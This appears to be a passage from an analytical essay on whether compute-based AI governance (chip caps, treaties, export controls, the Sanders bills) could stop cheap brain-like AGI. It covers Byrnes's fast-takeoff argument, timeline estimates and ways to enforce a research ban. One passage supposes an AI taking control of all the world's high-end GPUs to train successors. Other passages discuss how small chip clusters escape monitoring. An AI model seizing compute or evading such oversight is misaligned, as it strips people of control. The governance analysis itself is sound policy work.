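The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists. The treaty would at least make the run illegal without approval, but the chips would be outside the monitored facilities, and 16 H100s at peak speed could finish the run in about two weeks. The cap makes more sense for LLMs, because the same 16 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

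Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains why plans like this focus on training. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, so governments can watch the large clusters and let people keep using existing models. If one gaming GPU could both train and run an AGI, that difference would disappear, and Barnett accepts that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible.

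Chip export controls would do little better. They can stop a country from matching its rivals' largest data centres, but they can't keep ten chips away from a small team. By early 2023, Nvidia had reportedly sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s, mostly to people with gaming PCs. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* proposes a moratorium on new data centres in the United States until Congress passes safeguards. That would slow down LLM companies but wouldn't affect the small team. Byrnes thinks that knowing where every giant data centre is and what code it runs would help governments only marginally.

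Ordinary progress also weakens these rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to them. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the treaty would have to cut its cap of 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. AGI that needed little compute would cause the same problem all at once.

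A law can avoid the problem by banning AI based on its abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, does this. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, however little computation it used, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass Congress.

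The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own description, today's models already have such traits. By contrast, if Byrnes is right, the new kind of AI that would make AGI possible with little computation will show none of these traits until shortly before it becomes superintelligent, and the police would still have to find out who was building it.

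### The chips already exist

If someone finds an algorithm that makes much better use of existing chips, those chips can run it immediately. People call this unused potential a compute overhang. If each human-speed AGI needed 10^14 FLOP/s, the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B could run about 160,000 of them.

Some people conclude that it would be safer to invent AGI early, while there are fewer chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes replies that it is too late for that, because gaming PCs are already everywhere.

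The size of the overhang depends on the compute needed for training. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimated that all the world's high-end GPUs at the time, fewer than a million, could do about 10^26 FLOP a day. An AI that took control of them all could train one improved successor a day if each took 10^26 FLOP, the top of Cannell's range, or 5,000 a day if each took Byrnes's lower figure.

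### Byrnes's sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects superintelligence to follow very quickly once the new approach does anything impressive that LLMs can't. He guesses that getting from that point to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his reading, the same stage takes millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

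His main reason is that he expects the core of intelligence to be fairly simple. LLMs become useful early because they imitate what people have written, but imitation gives them less help beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would not have this shortcut and would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children developed without a grammatical language to copy. An AI that could do something similar would already have most of what it needs to go further. It could then improve by using more simulated neurons, running faster or sharing what its copies had learned. Byrnes can't think of anything that would hold such an AI back for years after it became impressive.

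On this account, the AI doesn't need to improve its own design for takeoff to be fast, though it might do so later. There would also be little warning. The developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for chips, and they would gain more from improving the system than from selling an early version. Governments might therefore have no weaker product to learn from. Byrnes allows that a group with a long lead and a well-kept secret could slow down to run tests, but he expects this to gain them months at most.

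### Would large companies stay ahead?

A company with a huge data centre could run the same algorithm as a small team at a much greater scale. Its AGI would be more capable, and might protect everyone against one run by a careless hobbyist. Byrnes doubts that it would, because an AI as good at science as John von Neumann might be able to create a pandemic even if better AIs existed elsewhere, and the companies might not use theirs for defence. As a comparison, he points out that powerful institutions have failed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. His worry about defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a small team would reach superintelligence first.

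Greenblatt objects that early versions will waste computation and so need a large cluster, which would make a small team less likely to win. He cites evidence from Go, where a version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best during one training run, with less than three times as much computation. But he thinks comparisons within a single run can make progress look faster than it is. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computation.

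If the same ratio applied to Byrnes's AGI, superintelligence would take between 6 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, that would take ten H100s 2 to 19 years, and Meta's cluster between ten hours and about four days. A better algorithm could still shorten the wait. But if the method leaked or its inventors published it, large companies would have a big advantage, and governments can watch them most easily.

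### Would the discovery be gradual?

Technologies that could make huge profits rarely appear suddenly, because people usually find and sell weaker versions first. Byrnes concedes this but lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that because natural selection works through small changes, each useful by itself, the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, 20 separate innovations. Researchers who had found only some of them might spend years with an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker. Another commenter replies that copying a finished machine is different from evolving one. Steam engines developed from simpler engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes adds that AI researchers already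 know about most of the brain's useful tricks outside the cortex.

The steam engine shows how a sudden jump could happen, but not that one is likely. Cannell thinks that intelligence needs fairly predictable amounts of computation, and that each year of smooth progress makes a hidden, far better design less plausible. The range of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess based on Byrnes's belief in a simple core, and anyone who doubts that belief has little reason to accept the range.

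### How much time would a new paradigm take?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that needing a new paradigm, or basic approach, wouldn't necessarily make AGI far away, as many people assume. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so we might expect an equally important advance in another nine years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so an advance of that size might take another 16 years.

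Alexander's figures fit a simple formula. Suppose the last breakthrough was *t* years ago, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere between that breakthrough and the next. Then:

chance of waiting more than x years = t ÷ (t + x)

The first two rows below cover Alexander's examples. The third covers the multi-layer neural network, which Alexander also lists as a landmark and dates to 1967.

| Advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
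|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think LLMs are a dead end should give a 25% chance that the new paradigm will arrive within three to five years. That is about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

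The formula's only input is the date of an earlier advance, so the answer depends on which advance one picks. Alexander chooses the first two because critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say that AI went wrong with LLMs. Byrnes's missing algorithm might be a bigger step than either, and AGI might need two or three breakthroughs in a row. If the formula supports a 25% chance of success within three years, it also supports a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. The formula is a good argument against confidence that AGI is decades away, but weak evidence that AGI is close.

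Alexander regards the law as an upper bound on the delay, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also expects companies to make full use of a new paradigm quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says that most of this time went into scaling up, and the data centres now exist. That may understate the work involved, because his own list of landmarks also includes the use of human feedback to train chatbots, in 2022, and a new paradigm might need follow-up inventions too.

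A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* gives a better reason to expect a breakthrough soon. Computation has only recently become cheap enough for researchers to run experiments that use as much of it as a human lifetime of thinking. The commenter estimates this at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. If AGI needs about this much, few people could have afforded to look for it earlier. Even so, the commenter gives only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress with LLMs stalls. Over the same period, the formula gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the transformer and a 38% chance of one as big as deep learning.

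### Would AI find the algorithm?

Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to the unproved Riemann hypothesis. A little over a year later, AI helped prove the hypothesis. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Claude took on more and more of the work and, by Alpöge's account, far surpassed him in the final stages.

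If finding the brain's algorithm is a similar kind of problem, AI may do more of the work than Byrnes expects. His comparison still has some force, since the hypothesis did stay unproved for 167 years. But the short, elegant answer he thought such a problem might have hasn't appeared yet. Understanding AI reports that even the rival draft Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI runs to 900 pages. Mathematicians are still checking that draft, and someone may find a shorter proof.

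The two problems also differ in how a solution can be checked. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it. Nobody can state precisely what the cortex's algorithm has to do, and the only way to test a candidate is to train it and see what it learns. Such tests may need little computation, though. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Meta's cluster could do that much computation in a minute at peak speed, so an automated researcher with such a cluster could test a thousand ideas of that size in a day. But it would miss an algorithm whose advantage appears only at a larger scale, as much of the transformer's does.

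Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up AI research. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company uses AI in its research. This estimate concerns improvements to LLMs, and an AI that is good at improving LLMs may not be good at finding an alternative to them.

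If AI does make the discovery, it will probably happen first at the company with the best AI researchers, rather than in Byrnes's small team. Governments would then have an obvious place to look. They might not have long to act, because an algorithm as simple as Byrnes's theory requires would also be easy to leak.

### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Without such a ban, they argue, ordinary progress would eventually make home computers dangerous, and a single invention could undermine the treaty with little warning. They admit that the treaty would fail if a different kind of AI that needed far less computation succeeded. The ban would start with certain kinds of machine learning and could later extend to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In Byrnes's scenario,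 people might not recognize that the dangerous approach was likely to lead to superintelligence until it was nearly finished.

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Another is to station inspectors inside AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Inspectors could also interview researchers, use AI to review companies' code or run sting operations. Monitoring would be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But that estimate is based on today's methods, and a neuroscientist whom nobody was monitoring might invent a brain-like algorithm.

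Scher also thinks a group of eight H100s is small enough to be effectively undetectable. He expects lone academics to make progress slowly, if at all, or through a new paradigm, which is what Byrnes's scenario describes. If AI systems do the research, they will be even harder to find than people, though monitoring them raises fewer legal objections.

A ban might gain a lot of time even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress were proportional to effort, a discovery that would otherwise take ten years would take at least 100. Both the guess and the assumption of proportionality are speculative.

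Byrnes thinks a ban is so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. He worries about people playing with toy models and publishing the results, and he calls regulating this work "a hell of an ask". He recalls that the US government once restricted exports of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

Governments could also abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. If AGI is cheap, many more people could build it, which weakens this reply unless the first to succeed took control. Enforcement would also be more intrusive, because it might require monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable.

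Byrnes adds that campaigns against LLMs may encourage the research he fears. People who want to replace LLMs can present themselves as allies of the campaigners, and often describe their work as making AI more "controllable" or "robust". Byrnes thinks most of them are sincere. He expects neither regulation nor a warning to arrive in time, so he is trying to work out how to make brain-like AGI safe before anyone can build it.
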